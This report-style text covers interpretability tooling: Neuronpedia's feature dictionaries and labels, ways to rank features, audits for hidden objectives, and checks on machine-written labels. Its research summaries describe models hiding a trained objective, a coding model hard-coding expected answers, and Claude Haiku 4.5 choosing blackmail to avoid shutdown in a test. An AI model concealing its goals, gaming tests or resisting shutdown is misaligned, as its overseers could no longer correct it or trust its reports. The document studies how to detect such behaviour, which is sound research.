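On 31 March 2025, Lin released Neuronpedia's code and more than four terabytes of data covering 11 models, including over 60 million features, 50 million labels and three billion activations. Anyone can now run a public or private copy of the site and load their own dictionary into it. By 2026, the site's home page listed about 35 releases and nearly 40 models, counting different versions of the same model separately.

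Three of the releases are suites of dictionaries that cover many parts of a model, and the table gives one example dictionary from each suite. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to.

| Suite | Made by | Models | Example dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | 16,384 features for the residual stream at layer 5 of the 2B model |
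| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS, at Fudan University | Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 features for the residual stream at layer 17 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 262,144 features in a transcoder at layer 5 of the 27B model |

A suite can include several dictionaries for the same place in a model. Llama Scope has a 32,768-feature dictionary for layer 17 as well as the larger one in the table. The Gemma Scope 2 example has about 85 times as many features as the layer where the game began had neurons.

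### What a feature's record contains

A feature's address, such as `llama3.1-8b@17-llamascope-res-131k:119906`, gives its model, layer, dictionary and index. Each feature's page has its own link, and a small change to the link returns the page's data in machine-readable form.

The next table shows what the site keeps with each kind of annotation. The last column lists information that would help later readers but is missing from the site's pages and public documentation. The underlying database may hold more.

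| Annotation | What the site keeps | Not shown or described |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The text, the labelling method, the model that wrote it and the account that requested it | A date; how confident the writer was; whether anyone has withdrawn it |
| Score | A number up to 100 and details of how the model arrived at it | A score for every label |
| Vote | Support for one label | The voter's reason; whether the voter tested the label |
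| Comment | Discussion of the feature | Which label the comment supports or disputes |
| List | A set of features with a description and comments | Evidence that each feature belongs there |

The record of the labelling method is the most detailed part. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* describes one method's settings and links to the exact line of code in a fixed version of the software. This is more than IDA or Ghidra records about why an analyst chose a name. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, which covers an older method, links only to the software in general and lists its settings as the default prompts from the main branch, which developers can change. Anyone repeating an old label would have to work out which prompts were in use at the time.

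Feature 119906 has two labels. GPT-4o mini wrote the first, "sentences that explain the purpose of a document", at the request of a bot. A user later requested the second from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a different method, and Claude described explanatory or instructional text that guides readers through information. Neuronpedia shows both labels, whereas Lumina would keep only the higher-scoring one as the current record. The name beside the second label is that of the user who requested it, although Claude wrote the wording. Nobody has left a comment explaining which label is better.

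Labels for the same feature sometimes conflict. For feature 3553 in a dictionary for the small model Gemma-2B, GPT-4o mini wrote a label about economic agreements or negotiations, while GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, using the same method, wrote labels about place names. At least one of these labels is probably wrong or incomplete. Visitors can vote for the label they prefer, but the documentation does not describe a way to mark another as refuted and keep it visible with the reason.

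Visitors can post counter-evidence in comments, and some early users did this well. In one exchange, apparently about a single direction, someone objected that "historical" was too broad for a direction active on Greek and Persian figures. Someone also suggested that it responded to titles containing "the" or "of". To test this, a user typed a sentence about characters from the game Diablo, and the direction was active on "the" in "Itherael the Archangel of Fate" and, very weakly, in "Deckard Cain the Elder". Someone then pointed out that "Sun Tzu" and "Albus Dumbledore" also activated the direction, though neither name contains "the" or "of".

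This exchange preserves a rejected hypothesis and the reason for rejecting it, which reverse engineers' databases rarely do. However, a later reader has to find the comments and work out which label they concern. Software that downloaded only the labels would miss the comments.

Neuronpedia keeps no record of most tests. According to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site does not save one-off tests of a feature because rerunning them takes little compute. If a visitor finds that a feature labelled as being about user interfaces is also active on a recipe, later visitors won't see that evidence unless the first one writes a comment. The site could let visitors attach a test to the label with one click, which would take far less effort than writing an explanation.

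Credit for annotations can also change or disappear. The site credits contributions to a public username, which the user can change at any time, and people can ask the site to delete their data. These rules make sense for privacy, but a researcher who cites a username as the source of a label may later find that the name has changed or the label is gone.

### How many labels do people write?

The available figures allow only a rough estimate. If the 50 million labels in the 2025 release included all 10,000 from the game, people had written about 0.02 per cent of them, or one in 5,000. The true share could be higher, because visitors could still write labels after the game closed, or lower, if the release left out some of the game's labels. Even 50 times as many human-written labels as the game collected would make up only 1 per cent of the release.

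With over 60 million features and 50 million labels, roughly 10 million features must have had no label of any kind. The number is probably higher, because some features, such as 119906, have several labels.

In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million "community explanations" on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, alongside its collection of 8.6 million neurons. The site's introduction attributes the explanations to "community researchers", who may well have used software. Language models almost certainly wrote most of the explanations, since writing them by hand at one minute each would take one person about 11 years of full-time work. The total may therefore not reflect a revival of volunteer labelling. If each explanation describes a different neuron, they cover about 15 per cent of the collection.

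Feature 75473 in the larger Llama Scope dictionary for layer 17 has only one label on Neuronpedia, "words and phrases related to online community and content creation platforms", which GPT-4o mini wrote for a bot. The feature's page shows no comments, and nobody has added the feature to a list. Four of the ten tokens it promotes are forms of "wiki", "/wiki" or the ending "edia", so a visitor might have suggested a narrower label. But a feature active on only 0.001 per cent of tokens is unlikely to attract visitors, and one page is weak evidence about the other 131,071 features in the dictionary.

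Some faulty labels are easy to spot. Among 20 recent labels for Gemma Scope 2 features on Neuronpedia, the label for feature 262094 is hundreds of words of the labelling model's reasoning. It includes a reminder to write between 3 and 20 words, runs through several ideas and breaks off before settling on one. The label for feature 261841 is "M". A length check would have caught both. The labels were new when the site listed them, so people had had little chance to correct them.

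A researcher could better estimate human involvement by drawing a random sample of features and counting how many have a vote, a comment, a label with no model's name attached, or a second label that a person requested. Comments and requested second labels would matter most, because they suggest that somebody doubted the first label or had something to add. According to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, all the site's data is available through the API, and some dictionaries can be downloaded in full. A sample from the downloads alone could be misleading if Neuronpedia exported the most popular dictionaries first.

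### Who has used the results?

Researchers have reused the dictionaries and the machine-written labels more visibly than the volunteers' work. Google's PAIR research group used labels for 16,384 Gemma Scope features to draw a map that places related features together. A language model then named the clusters. Many of the features concerned programming, which the group suggests reflects Gemma's training data. A map like this is still useful if some labels are wrong, because readers use it to see broad patterns, but anyone who picks a single feature from it would have to check that feature's label.

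The public circuit explorer reuses a feature dictionary but doesn't depend on its labels. Anthropic credits the Gemma Scope project with the transcoders used to make the explorer's graphs for Gemma. Without them, the two developers would have had to train their own transcoders before anyone could trace the Dallas prompt on a public model.

More recent work uses labels to search for useful parts of a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on their automated descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly, and readings from the Jacobian lens. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models' behaviour about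 as well as trained methods.

In this kind of work, a label only has to bring a promising neuron to the researcher's attention, because a later test shows whether the neuron is useful. The results suggest that machine-written labels can be useful well before anyone has reviewed them all. They don't show how much the labels contributed, because researchers also used passages and lens readings to select neurons.

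The study is also part of a return to neurons, the unit that Neuronpedia's early critics rejected. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. If this holds up, the game's original choice of neurons was better than it seemed in 2023, and labels for neurons would also outlast any particular dictionary.

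The clearest reuse of human annotation so far is Patel and colleagues' test of automatic grouping, which relied on 15 hand-labelled attribution graphs. These are a tiny fraction of what the site holds, but the test required examples that people had considered carefully, and more machine-written labels could not have replaced them.

### Is the effort too small to matter?

The main argument against relying on volunteers is the number of features. One person writing a label a minute would need more than 400 years of full-time work to label 50 million of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, starts from the view that people cannot feasibly interpret every feature by hand, and presents software that writes and scores the labels instead. Even with prizes and leaderboards, the game produced only enough labels to cover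 about a quarter of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons, or fewer if some neurons received several labels.

The arithmetic is convincing about coverage but less so about correction, because fixing a label that many researchers rely on does more good than labeling a feature nobody will open. But there is little sign so far that many people correct labels either. The site gives them few rewards for doing so, and a researcher who finds a mistake can publish it in a paper without returning to the feature's page.

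When Bloom and Lin relaunched the site in 2024, they compared it to the shared databases that biologists use for genomes. A researcher can link to a feature in a paper, and readers can open the same passages and test it without downloading a model or renting a processor. They can also search more than 50 million features by the meaning of their labels. Groups that use a public dictionary also avoid the cost of training their own.

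People's contributions suggest that this is the benefit they value. The home page lists five dictionary releases by David Chanin alone. In July 2026, Neuronpedia provided ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models and asked readers to send more, especially for larger models. It also reported a surge of outside contributions to SAELens, a library many people use to train and load dictionaries. These contributions take more skill than playing the game, but one can serve everyone who studies that model.

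The argument for hosting is stronger than the argument for volunteer labelling, although nobody seems to have measured how much research time Neuronpedia saves. Two researchers can use a stable link to reach the same feature, but if neither writes anything there, a third will have to repeat their work. Open-sourcing the code made the site less dependent on one overworked engineer, but also made it easier for groups to work in private copies. A correction in a private copy helps only that group until somebody exports it and Neuronpedia adds it to the public data.

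## Which of millions of features should be examined first?

One person spending a minute on each of 50 million features would need about 833,000 hours, or 417 working years, and ten people would examine only 2.4 per cent of them in a year. A minute is also optimistic, since correcting the label for the Arabic-script feature took several experiments. Researchers therefore have to choose which features to examine first. Reverse engineers can start from a revealing string or system call, but a dictionary has no such starting points and lists its features in arbitrary order, so software has to score the features and sort them.

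### Features that are never or always active

The easiest way to shorten the list is to remove dead features, which are active on no token in a large sample, and dense features, which are active on nearly every token. Dead features give the reader no examples to interpret, and a dense feature's examples may have little in common.

Whether a feature looks dead depends on the sample. Neuronpedia's dashboards use about 3.1 million tokens. If a feature is active on one token in ten million on average, it has a 73 per cent chance of being active on none of them. A feature that responds only to a secret trigger phrase could look dead in any sample of ordinary text, yet a safety researcher would want to find it. Dropping dense features carries a similar risk, because if training has taught a model to flatter everyone, the relevant feature might be active all the time.

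The threshold also depends on whether activity is counted by token or by text. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool whose overview page shows how often the features in a dictionary are active, measured as the share of texts in which a feature is active on at least one token. A feature active on 1 per cent of tokens would be active in about 40 per cent of 50-token texts if its activations were spread at random. A cut-off that works on Neuronpedia would therefore remove quite different features in SAEfarer.

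### Active is not the same as important

To investigate a puzzling answer from a model, a researcher can rerun the prompt, add up each feature's activation over the relevant tokens, and read the dashboards of the features with the highest totals. This takes little compute because one run scores every feature in the dictionary. However, features that are active on almost any text also score highly, and some features that fit the topic do not influence the answer.

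Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of such a feature. When the model is asked for the colour of grass in one word, two features with nearly identical dashboards are active. Both respond to "green" in computer code and promote forms of the word "green". The model still answered "Green" when the researchers inhibited the first feature, but answered "Red" when they inhibited the second.

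The direct way to find the second feature is to rank by effect:

effect of a feature = probability of the answer − probability of the answer with the feature inhibited

This needs an extra run for every feature on every prompt, so testing 1,000 active features on 100 prompts takes 100,000 runs. The result applies only to the prompts tested. For example, the first green feature would score about zero on the question about grass. But when the researchers asked for the hex code of green (the six characters that represent it on a web page), inhibiting that feature changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

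Connections between features could be a guide that takes less work. The first green feature connects mainly to features for writing hex codes, while the second connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers ranked these connections with a weighting similar to the one Ameisen and colleagues used to remove interference. They then made ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when inhibited, and the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify it.

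| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Average rank of the right feature (0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Top activations | 0.457 |
| Top activations and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top activations and connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, the full set of evidence moves the right feature from an average position of about 2.4 to about 2.1, a small gain measured on only ten groups. More strikingly, the evidence in the first two rows, which is the main evidence on a typical dashboard, is barely better than guessing. The researchers chose the groups to be confusing, so dashboards probably do better on ordinary features, but a safety audit is likely to involve features that look alike. For instance, Anthropic found several features related to desperation and tested them in a fictional scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing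 someone. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model choose blackmail when strengthened.

### Comparing two sets of texts

To keep features that are active on everything from ranking high, a researcher can collect texts where the model behaves one way and texts where it behaves another, then rank features by how much more often they are active in the first set.

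SAEfarer does this for models that sort texts into categories. Its main example is a model that labels news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, with a dictionary of 6,144 features. For each feature, the tool takes the articles that activate it and counts how many fall into each combination of predicted and true category. If 200 articles activate a feature and 30 of them are science articles that the model labelled as business, the feature scores 15 per cent for that mistake. A user can sort the whole dictionary by this score. The user can also replace either category with "any" or "different", for example to find the features that accompany the most errors of any kind.

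Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores show correlation, not causation. A feature can accompany a mistake without contributing to it, as the first green feature accompanied the answer "Green". The scores also treat faint and strong activations the same. In one example the researchers give, a feature's strongest activations all concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concern international conflict in general. A score that counts both equally could reflect the broader topic.

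Five PhD students who worked on interpretability tried SAEfarer, each in a two-hour session that included 30 minutes of free exploration. They gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good", and found the rankings helpful. When a feature had a high error rate, however, they often couldn't tell from the short snippets whether the model was wrong or the dataset had the article in the wrong category. If they copied a snippet into the test box, the feature could respond differently, because words outside the snippet had affected the original activation. Most wanted to see all the features active on one text. The study did not compare SAEfarer with another tool or check whether the participants' conclusions were correct, so it doesn't establish that the rankings lead people to the right features.

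Comparing thousands of features also produces false leads. If a researcher tests 50,000 features and accepts any difference with a p-value below 0.05, about 2,500 will pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives one in a million. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, compared answers in which a model hid its objective with answers in which it admitted it, and 43 features passed this correction. The difference appeared only when the researcher measured the model's replies alone instead of averaging over whole conversations. Some of the 43 also reflected language habits the model had before it was trained to deceive, so even a real difference may not be related to deception.

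Researchers can compare two models in a similar way by training one dictionary on both, which gives each feature a separate direction in each model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes picking out the features whose direction is much longer in one model than in the other, then using steering and ablation to check that the difference is real. This can reduce a huge dictionary to the features that a round of training may have added, but it cannot reveal a problem that both models share.

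### Searching labels and drawing maps

A researcher who has a concept in mind but no prompt can search the labels. Software converts the query and every label into vectors, then returns the labels with the highest cosine similarity to the query. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a tool around this kind of search in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*. A user loads a set of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and the tool retrieves every feature whose label has a similarity above 0.5 to one of them. The researchers applied it to Gemma-2-2B, which has dictionaries of about 65,000 features at each of 26 layers, or 1.7 million features in total.

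They argue that starting from chosen concepts is better than displaying every feature, because many features are poor or have several meanings, and the full picture may not mean much. This is sensible for someone with a specific question. But the search can find only concepts that somebody thought to include, and it matches a label's wording instead of the feature's behaviour. For example, a search for "fox" returned features about Fox News at layer after layer.

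Maps are for people who don't yet know what to search for. The usual method, UMAP, projects feature directions with thousands of dimensions onto a plane. It is meant to keep neighbours together but often fails. Yan and colleagues found two features about music albums that were each other's nearest neighbours in the model, but UMAP distorted the distance between them. Their tool therefore adds a second view, called a ball mapper, which covers the features with overlapping balls of a fixed radius, draws each ball as a dot, and joins two dots if their balls share a feature. One ball contained features for sugar, honey and bees, linking food and animals. The researchers did not test whether the second view helps people reach better conclusions.

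*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool that maps features at several levels of detail. It places 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2 according to the wording of their labels, which GPT-5 mini wrote, and picks landmarks that each stand for a group of similar features. A user starts with a few landmarks and opens one to see the features behind it. A landmark with a small group, or a point far from any cluster, may represent a rare concept. The researchers found a feature specific to dashes and list markers inside a larger punctuation cluster this way.

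Errors in the labels carry over to a map built from them, however. To show GPT-5 mini which token had activated a feature, the researchers put double angle brackets around it. Some labels describe those brackets as part of the original text, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler list "placeholder markers" written with such brackets among the groups they discovered. Part of that group may therefore come from the labelling instructions and not from the model. An odd label can also make an ordinary feature look rare, because the map measures how unusual the description is, not how often the concept occurs in text. The only evaluation is the researchers' own demonstration, so nobody knows whether a newcomer would notice such problems.

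### Looking for a hidden objective

The hardest test of feature search is an audit in which the searcher doesn't know what is wrong with the model. Anthropic ran one in 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the company trained a version of Claude to exploit 52 invented flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when it didn't belong in the dish. Further training taught the model to hide its objective when asked about it.

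Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. Sparse autoencoders helped researchers identify features that were active when the model was pursuing its objective, even on innocent questions. Other methods also worked. For example, the model sometimes revealed the objective when asked to write the user's next message, because nobody had trained it to conceal the objective in that role.

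The game is good evidence that an audit with deep access can succeed. It is weaker evidence for the usefulness of features, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. A team that found the invented flaws by reading that data would have won without using a feature dictionary.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment by training Llama 3.3 70B to have the same objective. They summed each feature's activation on the token that marks the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in one training set, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One, feature 30277, was active wherever the model exploited a flaw, for instance by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical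 and scientific text, including chemistry, so a search of the labels for "hidden goal" would almost certainly have missed it.

The researchers were unsure whether this feature would have helped a team that did not know the answer, and their doubt seems right. They recognised the pattern because they had the list of flaws. A team without it would have seen a chemistry feature that was strangely active on film recommendations. Still, an unexpected feature near the top of a ranking is a reason to investigate further, and the prompting methods they tried on the final model all failed.

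In *AuditBench*, a larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much a feature search helps an automated auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely admitted to. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses, with 16 attempts for each tool. The feature tool ran on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active features at each token. Another model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme.

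The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary chat alone. Sparse autoencoders added little on any type of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58 per cent without using internal information. It had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Features did help with one model, which was trained on documents describing its scepticism about AI regulation.

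| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the scepticism, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) | 14 |
| Varied first words for the target's replies | 15 |
| Varied openings for the target to continue | 15 |

Features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific policies. In another model, which cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the tool listed features about the format of programming problems. The agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A good ranking can help a searcher find the right evidence, but someone still has to think of the explanation.

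The low score was partly due to the set-up. The 50 prompts were general, so features that activate only in special circumstances were unlikely to appear. The agent, Haiku 4.5, was also a small model, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the same list. But the same agent succeeded in more than half of its attempts with each of the three tools in which a second model wrote varied prompts. On present evidence, an auditor with limited time should not start with the dictionary.

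### Is a complete catalogue worth having?

Some researchers want dictionaries to help show which concepts a model lacks, which a ranking cannot do. If a catalogue contained every concept a model uses, failing to find a dangerous one would be evidence that the model lacks it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a long-standing goal of this kind, the equivalent of a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Methods that start from a known problem cannot provide this complete view, because researchers use them to look only where somebody already suspects something.

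How much a failed search should lower an auditor's suspicion depends heavily on how complete the dictionary is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism. If the dictionary contains half of such mechanisms and the auditor recognises 80 per cent of those, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 6 per cent. If both figures are 95 per cent, it falls to about 1 per cent. Finding a suspicious feature wouldn't prove that the mechanism exists, either. A model needs some representation of blackmail to summarise a crime novel, and most of the desperation features that Anthropic tested did not produce blackmail.

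The opposing view is that researchers should pick an urgent problem and examine only the features it requires. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team had already published the post "Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks". It now aims to work directly on problems that matter for safety and to measure progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argued for tasks that researchers can test on today's models, and cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated. Researchers can discover that their answer to such a task is wrong, whereas they could add to a catalogue of features for years without learning whether it is useful.

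Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long focused on breaking models down into interpretable components to understand them fully. It now prioritizes work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not state and finding the causes of specific incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that investigators need to explain incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems.

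These reasons concern urgency and do not show that a complete catalogue is impossible, but they do affect who would build one. The two teams behind many of the best-known dictionaries now have other priorities, and some newer tools do not use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool beat the alternatives on an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. An investigator using the tool reads a description of the relevant activation instead of searching a list of features.

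### What the dictionaries leave out

Researchers have little reason to rely on an empty search today, because dictionaries omit much of what models represent. One sign of this is that models perform badly when researchers replace their activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting it on a scale where most of the range covers easy gains. He pointed out that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90 per cent, and still raise the prediction error only slightly.

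Leo Gao, who has trained very large sparse autoencoders, basically agreed. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to computing power is hard to do well, but thought the general point was true. Dictionaries have improved since the estimate was made in 2024, but the replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built in 2025 still matched the original model only half the time without corrections. Neither result shows which concepts are missing, and some of the damage may come from concepts that a dictionary includes but reproduces inaccurately.

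The training formula suggests that the missing concepts are often rare. Adding a feature reduces the average reconstruction error roughly in proportion to how often the concept occurs, multiplied by the square of its typical strength. A feature for a concept of strength 1 on one token in 1,000 therefore reduces the error about ten times as much as a feature for a concept of strength 10 on one token in a million (0.001 against 0.0001). A dictionary with limited space will tend to learn the first and skip the second. A hidden trigger or a seldom-used plan would be like the second. Larger dictionaries have room for more rare concepts, but they also add to the 417 years.

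Studying neurons would avoid part of this problem, because a model has a fixed number of them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and should study neurons directly. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, counted separately) had one main job, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata notes that the exact shares depend on how far into the weak activations the reader looks and on what counts as one job.

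If that holds up, labeling every neuron would be far less daunting for some models. At one minute each, the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take one person, working full time, about two and a half years. The list would include every neuron but not the attention heads, and a short label could still leave out the rare input on which a neuron does something else.

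## How accurate are machine-written feature labels, and can agents correct them?

Feature searches and maps depend on machine-written labels, and software also does most of the checking. The scores from these checks suggest that a typical label roughly describes what activates a feature but is often too broad or too narrow. Agents that run experiments can correct some of these mistakes, but the evidence for how much they help is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

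### How software writes and tests a label

In the usual method, software runs a large sample of text through the model and records where each feature is active. It then shows a language model some of the passages that activated the feature and asks for a short label. Finally, a model called the scorer uses only the label to predict where the feature is active in other passages. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

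Bills and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 for OpenAI's neuron labels. GPT-4 simulated each neuron by predicting its activation on every token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "I saw a blue cat" are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 0, 2 and 9. The correlation is about 0.98, because GPT-4 placed most of the predicted activity on "cat", the only word that activated the neuron.

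Predicting a feature's activation on every token is expensive, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes five cheaper scores. Llama 3.1 70B labelled each feature from 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200, and computing most of the scores would cost far more.

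| Score | What it tests | Cost per 100,000 labels | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Can the scorer predict the activation on every token? | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Can it pick out the passages that activate the feature? | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Can it tell whether the marked tokens are the active ones? | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Does the label make activating passages easier to predict? | Not given | 0.34 |
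| Embedding | Is the label's vector closer to those of activating passages? | $50 | 0.32 |
| Intervention | Does changing the feature make the model write text that fits the label? | Not given | Not given |

The human ratings covered 81 labels and about 700 passages. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings, at 0.69, but people and software would still rank many labels differently.

The scores also reveal different mistakes. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on verbs such as "is" in "this is technically correct syntax", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to more information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could easily recognise such a verb once it was marked. It scored only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because sentences that don't activate the feature also contain such verbs.

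In tests on more than 500 features, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Random labels scored 0.51 on both, so the typical label scored about halfway between a random label and a perfect one. The scorer may have caused some of the errors. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than Llama's, and both scored about the same as a person's. Newer models probably write better labels, but the similar scores suggest that the evidence given to the labelers also limited label quality.

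Choosing that evidence involves a trade-off. The strongest examples can mislead, as they did for one feature, where they led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. That label had a detection score of 0.74. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the label also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. For a feature about food, however, the wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the label based on the strongest examples scored 0.89.

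Intervention scoring is for features whose effect on the output is easier to describe than the text that activates them. One feature makes Gemma produce words about reputation, but the researchers found no simple description of its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. They also found that features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low detection or fuzzing score can therefore mean that the label describes the feature's inputs when it should describe its effect.

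### How the choice of negatives decides the score

A detection test also needs negatives, passages that do not activate the feature. Suppose a feature activates on "cat" only after a colour word, as in "blue cat", and the label is "the word 'cat'". The test uses ten activating passages and ten negatives, and the scorer applies the label correctly every time.

| Ten negatives | "The word 'cat'" | "'Cat' after a colour word" |
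|---|---|---|
| All on unrelated subjects | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Five unrelated, five with a plain "cat" | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| All with a plain "cat" | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The same incomplete label for the same feature can score anywhere from 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 100 per cent, depending on the negatives. With unrelated negatives, the test cannot distinguish it from the accurate label.

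The perfect score would be badly misleading in ordinary text. If one "cat" in 20 follows a colour word, someone who used the label to find where the feature is active would be wrong 19 times out of 20. But a random sample of negatives would rarely reveal this, because most passages don't mention cats. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* acknowledges that most features are active on less than 0.1 per cent of the data, so random negatives seldom contain the word that would separate a broad label from a precise one.

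Simulation has a similar weakness because researchers have usually run it only on passages that activate the feature. Every "cat" in those passages follows a colour word, so the label "the word 'cat'" predicts the activity perfectly. This may be why the broader label often won in the Neuronpedia game. A scorer given the more accurate label might also have predicted some activity on the colour word, and lost points for it.

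Unrelated negative examples are enough if a researcher only wants to separate texts about animals from texts about finance, but an auditor choosing between similar features needs negative examples that closely resemble the positive ones.

### Trying to prove a label wrong

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels on passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, which in the example above would include passages about plain cats. They found that this exposed biases in existing methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. Their method splits each label into components and refines it through a branching series of revisions. They report that both changes improve the labels.

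*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also replaces free text with a structured language. Its labels were as accurate as ordinary descriptions but shorter and more consistent. In such a format, the cat label could have separate parts for the colour and the animal, so a reader could change one at a time and see whether the feature was still active. Consistent wording would also make it easier for a shared database's software to detect that two people had proposed the same label.

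Near misses matter most for ambitious labels. Researchers might call a feature a "reasoning feature" because it is more active when a model works through a problem, but it could be responding to words that often appear in such text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, propose two checks. They insert suspect tokens into other text to see whether they activate the feature, and they use a language model to search for counterexamples. For example, if adding "wait, let me check" to a recipe activated a supposed reasoning feature, the label would need to mention the phrase.

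### When the feature misses its own concept

A precise label still misleads if the feature is inactive on some of the text that the label describes. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how common this is without using labels. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it, so if seven of the ten do, its sensitivity is 0.7.

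Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 met their conditions for testing. Most of these had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. They conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6 per cent of the group. The true share could be higher, because they excluded rare features and those that often became inactive on shortened passages. These exclusions removed nearly four-fifths of the sample and probably favoured simple features.

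The new passages appear to have been a fair test. Without knowing which passages had activated a feature, people rated 79 per cent of 62 that failed to activate it "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that did.

In early trials, the researchers also gave GPT-4.1-mini a machine-written label along with the example passages. The text it wrote was less likely to activate the feature than text written from the passages alone. After reading some samples, the researchers attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

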